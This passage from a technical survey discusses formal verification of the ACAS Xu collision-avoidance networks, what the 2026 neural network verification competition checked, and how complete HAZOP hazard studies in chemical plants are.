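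They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe, and proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took about 32 minutes. At sea level, 1,000 ft/s is about 90% of the speed of sound, so this range excludes most drones. The proof also has a gap, because the program checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 ft/s can cross a circle 1,000 ft wide in less than half a second. Neither the rounding nor this gap affects the counterexamples, which Bak and Tran replayed on the original networks. In one, the drone flies at 964 ft/s, just below the proved range.

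The failures are rare in random simulations. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, with speeds and angles drawn uniformly from their full ranges. Each batch averaged 17 near mid-air collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million. The drone never flew faster than 452 ft/s in the equal-altitude collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

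The method is also much faster than an earlier forward analysis, which took 227 hours of processor time on a simpler system with smaller networks and both aircraft speeds fixed. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran needed 61 seconds for the larger ACAS Xu networks. But they saved much of this time by adding rounding to the system, so an engineer relying on such a proof would have to install the same rounding in the aircraft.

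### Proved properties and real collisions

Reluplex had proved open-loop properties 3 and 4 for all five equal-altitude networks, but these networks still allowed near mid-air collisions, even under ideal conditions.

The two results are compatible. Property 3 applies too late for a turn to help, and any turn satisfies properties 3 and 4, even one towards the intruder. Only properties 7 and 8 cover an intruder catching up from behind, as in the case of the drone that turns back into the intruder's path, and both apply only when 100 s remain before loss of vertical separation.

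An analyst could have written an open-loop property for that case, but only after thinking of it. Bak and Tran's program found it without anyone having described it. Even the ten closed-loop scenarios had missed it. One of them has an intruder directly behind the drone, and the networks handled that scenario safely.

### Probabilities of collision

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) makes the related criticism that existing work with verifiers checks only properties "specified by a human designer" and ignores the closed loop. The paper calls for a more principled way to select properties, and starts from a model of how the aircraft moves. Its first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the Reluplex paper, although two other people worked on both.

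They also object to yes-or-no answers. If pilots can react wrongly and intruders can accelerate, some sequence of events will probably lead to a collision. The system would then fail any analysis that checks only whether a collision is possible, however unlikely that sequence is.

Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision. They applied their method to VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. They divide the possible states into cells, and a verifier finds the set A(c) of advisories that the network could give somewhere in cell c. The bound for a cell is

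Pr(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · Pr(c′),

where the sum is over the next cells c′, and T is the probability of moving from c to c′ in one second under advisory a. Near-collision cells have probability 1, and the program works outwards from them. It assumes the worst possible advisory in each cell and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to.

In the model, the intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, with equal probability. The aircraft responds to each advisory one second late, and after an alert it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For encounters that start 40 s before loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605 from the worst starting cell, and 0.0473 if both aircraft begin in level flight.

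These numbers depend partly on how finely the program divides the cells. In a simplified version of the problem, the bound was 1.0 before the researchers refined the critical cells and 0.0268 afterwards. The full analysis took ten days, and they expect that more computing time would lower the bound further. To compare the bound with aviation targets, such as the limit of less than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ flight hours that Clavière and colleagues cite, we would need to know how often such encounters occur.

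A human designer still chose the 20% and the g/8, and different values would give a different bound. But researchers can compare these numbers with records of how pilots and aircraft behave, which is hard to do for the score of 1,500 in property 1.

### The lookup table's own safety

The ACAS Xu networks replace a table, and proving that they agree with it would be enough only if the table were safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined whether a different table in the same family was safe, as part of that system's development. That table gives climb and descend advisories to airliners.

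They first worked out a safe region for each advisory: the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory avoids a near mid-air collision. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, approaching each other at speed v, and the system advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. If the pilot responds immediately and accelerates upwards at g/4, about 8 ft/s², the climb is safe if the distance r satisfies

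r > 500 + v · (100/25 + 25/(2·8.04)) = 500 + 5.55v.

The bracketed term is the time needed to gain 100 ft. At a closing speed of 1,000 ft/s, the advisory must come when the intruder is at least 6,050 ft away. If the table first advises this climb when the intruder is 5,000 ft away, that entry lies outside the safe region.

The full analysis allows the pilot up to five seconds to react, or three if the system is strengthening an earlier advisory. It assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that keeps a constant speed and direction. Jeannin and colleagues proved the regions correct with a theorem prover and compared them with the table's entries. The table combines a sub-table of about 38 million points with a smaller one.

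They found parts of the table that are provably safe and others where following its advisories could lead to a near mid-air collision. An earlier paper on the same work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, also discusses conflicts between the safety theorem and the real system. Not every conflict means a crash. The comparison rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but ACAS X might strengthen or reverse that advisory in time. A later version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, accounts for subsequent advisories.

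A faithful copy of this table would include its unsafe entries. The conflicts do not show that the ACAS Xu table is unsafe, since its advisories are different. But one of Bak and Tran's cases suggests that even a perfect copy of the ACAS Xu table might not prevent every collision. The slow drone collides although the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, so a table with the same range would probably fail in the same way.

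A better property would require the network's advisory to lie within the safe region, whether or not it matches the table. A network could then pass the check despite harmless differences from the table, but it would fail if it copied an unsafe entry. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* takes this approach.

### Hazards that the collision property leaves out

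The ACAS Xu proofs described here all assume that the intruder flies straight, so they don't cover encounters with a turning intruder. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated both cases, with the two aircraft at the same altitude and the other variables drawn at random. Straight-flying intruders led to about 8 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, close to Bak and Tran's rate of 11. Intruders turning at a constant rate led to between 411 and 599 per million.

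Sheikhi and Bak propose further variants for researchers to verify, with position errors of 100 ft, slightly inaccurate turns and delays of up to 0.25 s. In 2023, they believed that existing tools could not verify even the full problem without these complications. They also note that a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the drone can always cause a collision, so any provable property has to exclude some intruders.

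| Study | System | Intruder | Sensor error | Response to advisories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | ACAS X table for airliners | Constant speed and direction | None | Up to 5 s late | Some entries safe, others in conflict with the safe region |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 5 networks, one pair of speeds | Straight | None | 1 s late | 90.3% of starting states proved safe |
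| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 5 networks, ten scenarios | Straight | None | Exact, updated every 2 s | All ten proved safe |
| Katz and colleagues | VerticalCAS | Random vertical acceleration | None | 1 s late, sometimes in the wrong direction | Collision probability at most 0.0605 |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu, 45 networks, all speeds | Straight | None | Immediate and exact | Near mid-air collisions found |
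| Sheikhi and Bak | ACAS Xu, simulation only | Straight or constant turn | None | Immediate | About 8 to 599 near mid-air collisions per million at equal altitude |

Better tools could relax some of these assumptions within the same model. Other hazards need a different model or a different property, and someone has to identify them first:

- **A second intruder.** A turn away from one aircraft can put the drone in the path of another. Clavière and colleagues propose modelling several drones in future work.
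- **A lost sensor.** ACAS Xu relies on transponder signals, radar and cameras. If they fail to detect an intruder, the system gives no advisory, and the aircraft may collide even though the networks work perfectly.
- **An intruder that also avoids collisions.** If both aircraft turn towards the same side of the sky, their manoeuvres can cancel out. ACAS X can coordinate advisories between equipped aircraft, but the analysis by Jeannin and colleagues does not include this.
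- **A lost data link.** According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, ACAS Xu sends its advisories to remote pilots. A pilot whose link to the drone has failed cannot carry them out.
- **Terrain.** A drone that turns away from an intruder and hits a hillside satisfies the property, because the formula refers only to the distance between two aircraft.

The property also allows unnecessary turns, so a system that sent the drone on a long detour around every distant aircraft could satisfy it. Properties 6 and 10 from the 2017 list would still be useful alongside it.

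## What the 2026 neural network verification competition checked

Every year, developers of verification tools compare them in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Researchers propose the benchmarks, so the competition is a useful sample of what the field tries to prove. Ladner and colleagues reprint the proposers' descriptions of 23 of the 30 benchmarks from 2026, and most of the descriptions give some reason for the choice of network or property. The organizers had not yet obtained descriptions of the other seven.

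A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

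The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended track, which accepts any benchmark with at least one vote from the teams. The 2025 competition had 16 and 9, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every benchmark got at least one vote in both years, so in practice the proposers decide what the competition checks. For 13 of the 23 benchmarks with descriptions, at least one proposer also entered a tool. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks, helped propose seven. Collins Aerospace is the only company among the named proposers.

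### A count by origin

Ladner and colleagues do not sort the benchmarks by where their properties came from. The classification below is an editorial judgement based on the proposers' descriptions. Each benchmark counts once, under one of the four origins:

- **Hazard:** the proposers name a dangerous situation and the property rules it out, even if they do not explain how they got from one to the other.
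- **Engineering requirement:** the property describes something the network must do to be useful.
- **Reference behaviour:** the property compares the network with another model.
- **Convenience:** the property exists to test tools, or it is a robustness property and the proposers do not connect the size of the change to anything that happens in use.

If the content of a property has one origin and its numbers another, the content decides.

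| Benchmark | Instances | What has to hold | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | The ten properties from 2017 | Hazard |
| cersyve | 12 | A controlled system stays within its safety constraints | Hazard |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | A chatbot's filter recognizes a sensitive question in any wording | Hazard |
| cGAN | 21 | An image generator shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | Engineering requirement |
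| Collins RUL | 62 | Estimates of a part's remaining life are plausible | Engineering requirement |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | A controller brings a drone to its target state | Engineering requirement |
| ml4acopf | 69 | Predicted power flows respect the limits of the grid, within a tolerance | Engineering requirement |
| NN4Sys | 194 | Predictions for databases and video streaming have bounded errors | Engineering requirement |
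| LinearizeNN | 60 | An aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a simpler model | Reference behaviour |
| Certified training | 60 | Small pixel changes do not alter an image's label | Convenience |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | The same | Convenience |
| CORA | 180 | The same | Convenience |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | The same | Convenience |
| Traffic signs | 45 | The same | Convenience |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | The same | Convenience |
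| ViT | 200 | The same | Convenience |
| YOLO | 72 | Small pixel changes do not hide an object from a detector | Convenience |
| Distribution shift | 72 | A slanted handwritten digit keeps its label | Convenience |
| MetaRoom | 100 | An object keeps its label when the camera moves slightly | Convenience |
| Relusplitter | 120 | Properties from four older benchmarks, many on harder versions of the networks | Convenience |
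| SAT ReLU | 100 | Logic puzzles in the form of networks | Convenience |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | Artificial properties, some with hidden counterexamples | Convenience |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | The output is above or below a random number | Convenience |

By this classification, 3 benchmarks take their properties from hazards, 5 from engineering requirements, 1 from a reference behaviour and 14 from convenience. Hazards account for a larger share of the instances, 1,278 of 3,223, but 1,080 of the 1,278 come from one benchmark, safeNLP.

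All three hazard entries are doubtful. The ACAS Xu properties have mixed origins, and the benchmark counts as hazard-based only because properties 3 and 4 make up 90 of its 186 instances, more than any other origin. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) attribute nine of the properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. This is probably well informed, since Guy Katz is a co-author, but it comes eight years after the proofs and doesn't explain why the engineers wrote those properties. For safeNLP, the proposers mention both harmful medical advice, which is a hazard, and an EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they are not human, which is closer to an engineering requirement. For cersyve, the dangerous states are part of the control task, and the proposers don't name any loss.

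Other benchmarks could also be classified differently. Many of the Collins properties are robustness checks around random data points, and the cGAN proposers mainly wanted the competition to include image generators, so both could count as convenience. MetaRoom and the distribution-shift benchmark model changes that do happen in use, so both could count as engineering requirements. Depending on how these four are classified, convenience accounts for 12 to 16 of the 23 benchmarks, which is a majority in every case. The hazard count could fall to zero, since none of the 23 descriptions traces a property back to a loss.

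The mix of sources is different for the four benchmarks that involve a controller: ACAS Xu, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU and LinearizeNN. Two count as hazard-based, one as an engineering requirement, one as a reference behaviour and none as convenience. Together they contain 338 instances, about a tenth of the total. Two other benchmarks are borderline: ml4acopf, whose predictions could set the output of power stations, and Relusplitter, which reuses some ACAS Xu networks.

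This sample leaves out most closed-loop work on controllers, which has its own competition. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a category for neural network control systems in ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for tools that verify physical systems over time. It ran again in 2026, judging by the reference list of *NNV3* (2026), a paper on one of the VNN-COMP tools.

### Realistic images

Eight of the 14 convenience benchmarks check local robustness to pixel changes. This is the default property for any network that takes images as input, partly because nobody knows how to write a better precondition.

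The braking controller takes two numbers, and an analyst can state a sensible range for each. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and nearly all of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ combinations look like static. There is no correct answer for static, so the property should cover only the images the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers usually replace it with small regions around the images in a dataset. Those images are realistic, and near-copies of them presumably are too.

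In the ViT benchmark, each colour value in an image may change by at most 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The set of allowed images contains up to 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the original, which all look the same to a person. It doesn't include images of the same scene in the rain or from a step to the left.

A few proposers define realistic changes differently. The distribution-shift benchmark uses a second network that slants handwritten digits, so its property covers only the images that network can produce. MetaRoom, intended for indoor robots, covers camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a moving robot's camera would shake.

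For safeNLP, a program rewrites each question in several ways and turns every version into 30 numbers. The precondition is the smallest box that contains all the versions. Some points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, and a user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

Proposers sometimes describe a broader problem than their property covers. The traffic-sign benchmark's proposers mention partly hidden signs, but none of its 45 instances covers an obstruction such as a branch in front of a stop sign. The instances come from three random images for each of three networks, with five limits on how much each pixel may change.

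### Choosing instances by difficulty

The ViT proposers started with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They removed every image for which an attack, an automated search for a pixel change that causes a misclassification, succeeded within 1,000 restarts. They also removed images that a basic verifier easily proved robust, then picked 100 of the rest at random for each of two networks. This selection makes sense for a contest, but it left few or no known counterexamples in the benchmark, which makes it less able to detect tools that wrongly report an image as robust.

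In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while second-placed α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the rules overturn a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed the images where counterexamples were easy to find. They acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track.

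The certified-training benchmark contains instances that its proposer selected by running time. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and sorted them by how long they took. He chose 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances (30%) from the properties that the tool failed to settle within the limit, which were 5% of the original set.

Difficulty also influenced properties with a physical meaning. In ml4acopf, a network predicts the solution to a standard power grid problem, which is to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of the equipment. The properties are physical limits on power balance, the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the voltage. The network cannot satisfy these limits exactly, so each property allows a small violation. The proposers adjusted that allowance, and how far demand may vary, by testing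 whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample.

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW and the allowance is 5 MW. A proof then shows that the predicted flow never exceeds 105 MW for the given range of demand. Whether the line can carry 105 MW depends on the line and the weather, and an attack on the neural network provides no information about either. An engineer would have to set the allowance from the line's rating and then check whether the proof still succeeds.

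The NN4Sys proposers write that they "tailored" their networks and specifications to suit the competition. One application is a learned index, which predicts where a database has stored a record. The original design has several small networks in a tree, and the first one decides which network runs next. Verification tools handle this choice badly or not at all, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree, and the proofs apply to that network.

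### Stability and safety certificates

LSNC-ReLU and cersyve each turn a closed-loop property into a question about a single control step, using an extra function that assigns a number to each state of the machine.

In LSNC-ReLU, the machine is a simulated drone that can move in two dimensions, and the function is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target state, such as hovering in one place, and positive everywhere else. If next(x) is the state one step after x under the controller, the main condition is

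V(next(x)) < V(x) for every state x with V(x) < c, except the target.

The value of V then falls with every step. A drone that starts in the region V < c therefore stays there and approaches its target. Proving this for one step is enough because the same condition applies at the next state.

Each of the competition's 80 instances covers only a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so no instance requires this proof over the whole region. The two best tools solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and received full marks. For someone who wants to fly the drone, the 12 counterexamples matter more, because a single one invalidates the certificate for any region that contains it, even if the condition holds in every other ring. If all 12 lie far from the target, a smaller region around it might still be stable.

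Stability involves no unsafe set. The shape of the region comes from training, and the property is defined without reference to walls or people. An engineer could connect it to a hazard by choosing c so that the region V < c contains no obstacles, since the drone never leaves the region. Losing stability can crash a drone, so someone could reasonably count this benchmark as hazard-based, although its proposers describe no such accident. The proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, which avoids trigonometric functions, so the proof also depends on how accurate that approximation is.

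In cersyve, the function is a safety certificate B, which labels a state safe if B(x) ≤ 0. The verifier checks two conditions:

1. If B(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
2. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next(x)) ≤ 0.

Together they guarantee that a system that starts in a safe state never violates the constraint.

For the braking car, the constraint could be that the distance d to the obstacle stays above zero. A certificate that labels every state with d > 0 as safe meets the first condition but not the second, because a car moving at 20 m/s and 1 m from the obstacle hits it before the next command. A better certificate labels a state as safe if d > v²/12, the stopping distance on a dry road. This certificate meets both conditions if the network brakes fully whenever the earlier property requires it and the car never speeds up.

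This automates part of deriving a property from a hazard. Someone states that the car must not touch the obstacle, and the second condition forces the certificate to exclude every state from which contact is unavoidable. A person still has to supply the original constraint and the model behind next(x), which is wrong when the road is wet. The cersyve constraints belong to nine common control tasks, and the proposers do not explain who chose the constraints or what harm they prevent.

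The method is fast on small problems. The 12 instances had a total time limit of about 20 minutes, and three tools settled all of them, proving 6 and finding counterexamples to the other 6. Clavière and colleagues, by contrast, needed 12 days to track ACAS Xu encounters forward in time. But the cersyve systems have only two to six state variables, and the method requires training a certificate first. The preconditions are also unusually broad, covering the whole bounded state space.

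### Constraints inside the network

Proposers write their properties in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input array and one output array, so it cannot compare two networks or two runs of the same network. It also has no trigonometric functions. A small box around an image fits this format well, but Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. A program can easily generate those lines, but few people would read them to check whether the property is the right one.

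For other properties, proposers often moved part of the specification into the network:

- In LinearizeNN, the permitted range of the output depends on the input. The proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a layer that calculates the simpler model's answer.
- In ml4acopf, extra layers use sines and cosines to calculate by how much each prediction violates the limits of the grid.
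- In cersyve, the controller, the equations of motion and the safety constraints are all part of a single network.

This works, but it hides assumptions. If someone makes a sign error in the extra layers, the tool will correctly prove the wrong property, and the short specification file won't show the mistake. *VNN-LIB 2.0* raises another objection to merging networks, which is that the tool no longer verifies the file people deploy.

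Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one property and networks with several inputs and outputs. A property can also refer to values inside a network, and its writer can specify the type of number. If the writer chooses real numbers, the tool may ignore rounding errors, and the writer accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

The new version also defines multiplication between variables, so an analyst can write the braking property, which contains v². Tools may reject such properties, and the new version still lacks sines and cosines, so the ml4acopf workaround remains necessary. Sources disagree about whether linear constraints are new. Ladner and colleagues list them as missing from version 1.0, while *VNN-LIB 2.0* states that the arithmetic operations are the same as before. Version 1.0 had no formal definition and different tools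 accepted different variants, which may explain the disagreement.

All 24 regular benchmarks were available in the new format in 2026, and four of the six extended ones were available only in that format. One of the four, "adaptive cruise control non-linear", appears to be about one car following another. The winning tool settled all 50 of its instances, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify a nonlinear property of a controller.

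A property can be written in a more expressive language without any reason being given for it. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances of another new benchmark, "monotonic ACAS Xu". Without a description, readers cannot tell whether the networks are faulty or whether there was never a good reason to expect them to be monotonic.

### The purpose of a competition

Proposers have a good reason to choose properties by difficulty, even if critics see this as choosing for convenience, because the stated goal of VNN-COMP is to compare methods by scalability and speed. A property that every tool proves in two seconds, or that no tool can settle, doesn't help with this comparison, however important it is to safety. One entrant submitted a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of the 150 instances in a malware detection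 benchmark.

Artificial problems can also be better than realistic ones for finding errors in the tools. The SAT ReLU proposer knows the correct answer to every instance because he built the networks from logic puzzles he had already solved. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark. On SoundnessBench, which has hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Safety engineers need to know about these errors because a false proof of a well-chosen property could be worse than no proof.

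Faster tools also help people whose properties come from hazards. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including the five checks that Reluplex had left open. Much of that progress came from research on problems unrelated to aircraft.

This defence holds when people use the results to compare tools, but not when they treat the benchmarks as a guide to which properties matter. An engineer who copies a robustness property for a new controller gets a formula that tools can handle, but its proposers may have chosen the numbers to make the competition interesting. Developers who improve their tools only to raise their scores will put much of their effort into checking small boxes around images, because more benchmarks use these than any other kind of property.

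The results also don't show how often proofs of robustness succeed in general. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the certified-training instances, but the proposer deliberately included many hard cases. An instance counts as solved if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a solved instance may be unsafe. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN received the maximum score of 100 for solving 80% of the instances, all by finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties. No tool proved any of the 45.

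## How complete HAZOP studies are in process plants

To verify safety properties that come from hazards, engineers first need a list of hazards. Chemical plants have used HAZOP to produce such lists since the 1960s, long enough for researchers to compare the lists with accidents, financial losses and the findings of other teams. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in 1963 while studying the design of a phenol plant. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) reports that it spread much faster after the gas release at Bhopal in 1984, and that the oil and gas industry embraced it after a Texas refinery released hydrogen fluoride in 1987. Engineers have since adapted it to software and, more recently, to machines with learned components.

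### The procedure

A HAZOP team usually has five to ten members. They include a leader who is independent of the design, a scribe, a design engineer and someone who operates or will operate the plant. They work from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument. The leader divides these drawings into nodes, each a pipe or vessel small enough to discuss at once. For each node, the team then goes through these steps:

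1. State the design intent, meaning what the node should do and within what limits.
2. Choose a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combine it with a guide word to get a deviation, such as NO flow.
3. Look for causes that could realistically produce the deviation.
4. Work out the consequences, normally on the assumption that active protection such as automatic shutdowns fails.
5. List the existing safeguards and decide whether they are enough.
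6. If they are not, recommend an action and name someone to carry it out.

The seven usual guide words are NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, AS WELL AS (something extra is present or happens), PART OF (only some of the intent is achieved) and OTHER THAN (something completely different happens).

How a team divides a plant into nodes is partly subjective. Primatech, a consultancy that trains HAZOP leaders, expects different divisions of the same plant to give equivalent results, but notes that nobody has proven this empirically. It also warns that companies may miss scenarios when they merge pipes and vessels into "super nodes" to save time.

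### A cooling-water line

Suppose a reactor runs at 80°C and the reaction inside it gives off heat. Every hour, 20 m³ of water enters a jacket around the reactor at 20°C and leaves at 30°C, which removes about 230 kW. The node is the pipe that supplies this water, and its design intent is to deliver 20 m³/h at no more than 20°C whenever the reactor is running. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

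| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO flow | The pump stops, or a fitter leaves a valve closed after maintenance | The reactor overheats and the reaction may run away | High-temperature alarm | Stop the chemical feed automatically when the water stops |
| LESS flow | Dirt partly blocks a strainer | The reactor warms up | High-temperature alarm | Install a flow meter with its own alarm |
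| MORE flow | The control valve sticks open | The reactor cools, the reaction slows and unreacted chemicals build up | None | Stop the feed at low temperature too |
| REVERSE flow | Pressure drops in the supply main | Warm water from the jacket reaches other reactors | Check valve | Inspect the check valve every year |
| MORE temperature | A cooling-tower fan fails on a hot day | The water removes less heat | High-temperature alarm | Calculate the warmest water the reactor can tolerate |
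| AS WELL AS (composition) | The jacket wall corrodes | Chemicals leak into the water, or water into the reactor | None | Test the returning water |

The MORE flow row shows the method's value, because it identifies a danger in too much cooling, which few people would worry about. If the feed continues while the reactor is cold, the unreacted chemicals can all react when it warms up again and release more heat than the jacket can remove.

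The LESS flow row is vague because it covers drops in flow with very different effects. At 14 m³/h, the water has to leave at about 34°C to carry away the same heat, which is probably harmless. At 4 m³/h it would have to leave at 70°C, but water that close to the reactor's own temperature cannot absorb heat fast enough, so the reactor heats up. Wu and Lind point out that a HAZOP usually leaves out the size and duration of a deviation, so an engineer would have to calculate a threshold before turning this row into a safety requirement. The requirement could be that the controller shall stop the feed within 10 seconds of the flow falling below, say, 12 m³/h. This follows one of Thomas's templates and is specific enough to verify.

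### Relative completeness

With five parameters (flow, pressure, temperature, level and composition) and seven guide words, each node has 5 × 7 = 35 possible deviations, so a plant with 40 nodes has 1,400. Many of these are meaningless, such as REVERSE temperature or a change of level in a full pipe. Wu and Lind say that teams sometimes consider as many as 10 to 20 deviations per node. A careful scribe can still record all 1,400, marking some "not applicable", and an auditor can check that none is missing.

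This completeness is relative, because the team has examined every item that the method generates from its drawings, parameters and guide words but may not have found every hazard. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, find HAZOP attractive because it covers deviations so fully, but they add that a team may still fail to recognize a cause or consequence of a deviation it has discussed. In the NO flow row, for example, the team might think of the pump and forget the valve. It could still catch the valve under LESS flow or in the reactor's own node. Rushton and colleagues consider this redundancy a strength, but they say it also bores people and makes them less willing to suggest causes.

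The distinction helps with an old dispute about whether a hazard analysis can ever be complete. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. He argues in a mailing-list post, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (Ladkin, 2016), that any decent method comes with a relative completeness test, though usually an informal one. But he had written in an earlier article, *Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005), that common methods such as HAZOP cannot answer the question "Have you thought of everything?" Both statements can be true, because the test covers only what is in the description of the system.

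Ladkin proposes making that description explicit. The analysts start with an extremely simple description and list every object in it, with every property and relation of those objects. They apply the guide words to this list, then add a little detail and repeat the process until they reach the actual design. At each step they prove mathematically that the new description is consistent with the one before. If the proofs hold, only the first description leaves any doubt about whether the requirements are complete, and it is short enough to check by eye. His group had used such a chain of proofs for a mobile-phone protocol, which they first described as a queue in which messages come out in the order they went in. He concedes that other systems may be harder to describe so briefly. A chemical plant probably is, since its hazards depend on corrosion, weather and what maintenance workers do.

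Even relative completeness can be hard to check afterwards. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten companies operating offshore installations and found that only a minority recorded an entry for every guide word. A few recorded only the items that led to an action. If REVERSE flow is missing from such a record, nobody can tell whether the team dismissed it or never discussed it.

### Combinations of deviations

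Suppose if the cooling water fails, the operators can stop the reaction by injecting a chemical called an inhibitor, which the reactor's stirrer mixes in. The team examines NO flow in the water line and is satisfied because of the inhibitor. It examines a stopped stirrer in the reactor node and is satisfied because the cooling jacket still removes heat. But a power cut stops the water pump and the stirrer together, so the jacket can't remove enough heat and the stirrer can't mix in the inhibitor.

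To rule out such surprises, a team would have to examine pairs of deviations. The number of pairs is

1,400 × 1,399 / 2 = 979,300.

If the team spends five minutes on each single deviation, the 1,400 take 117 hours, or 29 four-hour sessions. At the same speed, the pairs take about 81,600 hours, or 82 years at 250 sessions a year. Some pairs are impossible, such as NO flow and MORE flow in the same pipe at the same time, but even if nine in ten were impossible, the rest would take eight years. If the team considered only pairs within the same node, there would be 595 per node and 23,800 in all. That would still take two years, and it would miss the pair involving the pump and the stirrer, which are in different nodes.

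Teams use shortcuts to cover combinations of deviations and failures. Assuming that active protection has failed already covers one important kind of combination, a deviation together with a broken safeguard. Teams can also look for single events that cause several deviations at once, such as a power cut, but they don't always do so. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared three HAZOP studies with another method and found that the teams had assumed a power failure was covered because they had considered the failure of each machine separately. The same assumption can fail for instrument air, the compressed air that moves control valves, because losing it can affect many valves at once.

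### Checking HAZOP against accidents

For more than forty years, researchers have tried to measure what hazard analyses miss. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981), from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. Taylor held that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. Operation is a useful but slow test, because a running plant only gradually reveals hazards that the analysts did not list. Rushton and colleagues note that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not be enough to rule out the rare failures that matter most.

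One way to speed this up is to collect accidents from many plants. At VTT, Finland's technical research centre, Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, gathered descriptions of 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They evaluated four methods:

- HAZOP;
- action error analysis, which looks for mistakes in operators' actions;
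- failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), which looks at how each component could fail;
- the management oversight and risk tree (MORT), which also covers the organization.

For each incident, they judged which contributing factors the methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. They did not carry out new analyses of the plants.

The overall share was 55%, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information. The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnoses of the process state. In the cooling-water example, a method with this profile would be more likely to identify the blocked strainer than the operator's error of blaming the thermometer when the temperature rises.

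Those figures cover all four methods. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report that HAZOP alone had a validity of 71% and a coverage of 89% in Suokas's experiments. Validity is the share of hazards in accident reports that the method identified. Coverage is the share it identified of the hazards found by anyone in the experiment, and it is more lenient because it counts only the kinds of hazard that the method is designed to find. Caseley and colleagues also mention that in one of Suokas's cases the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

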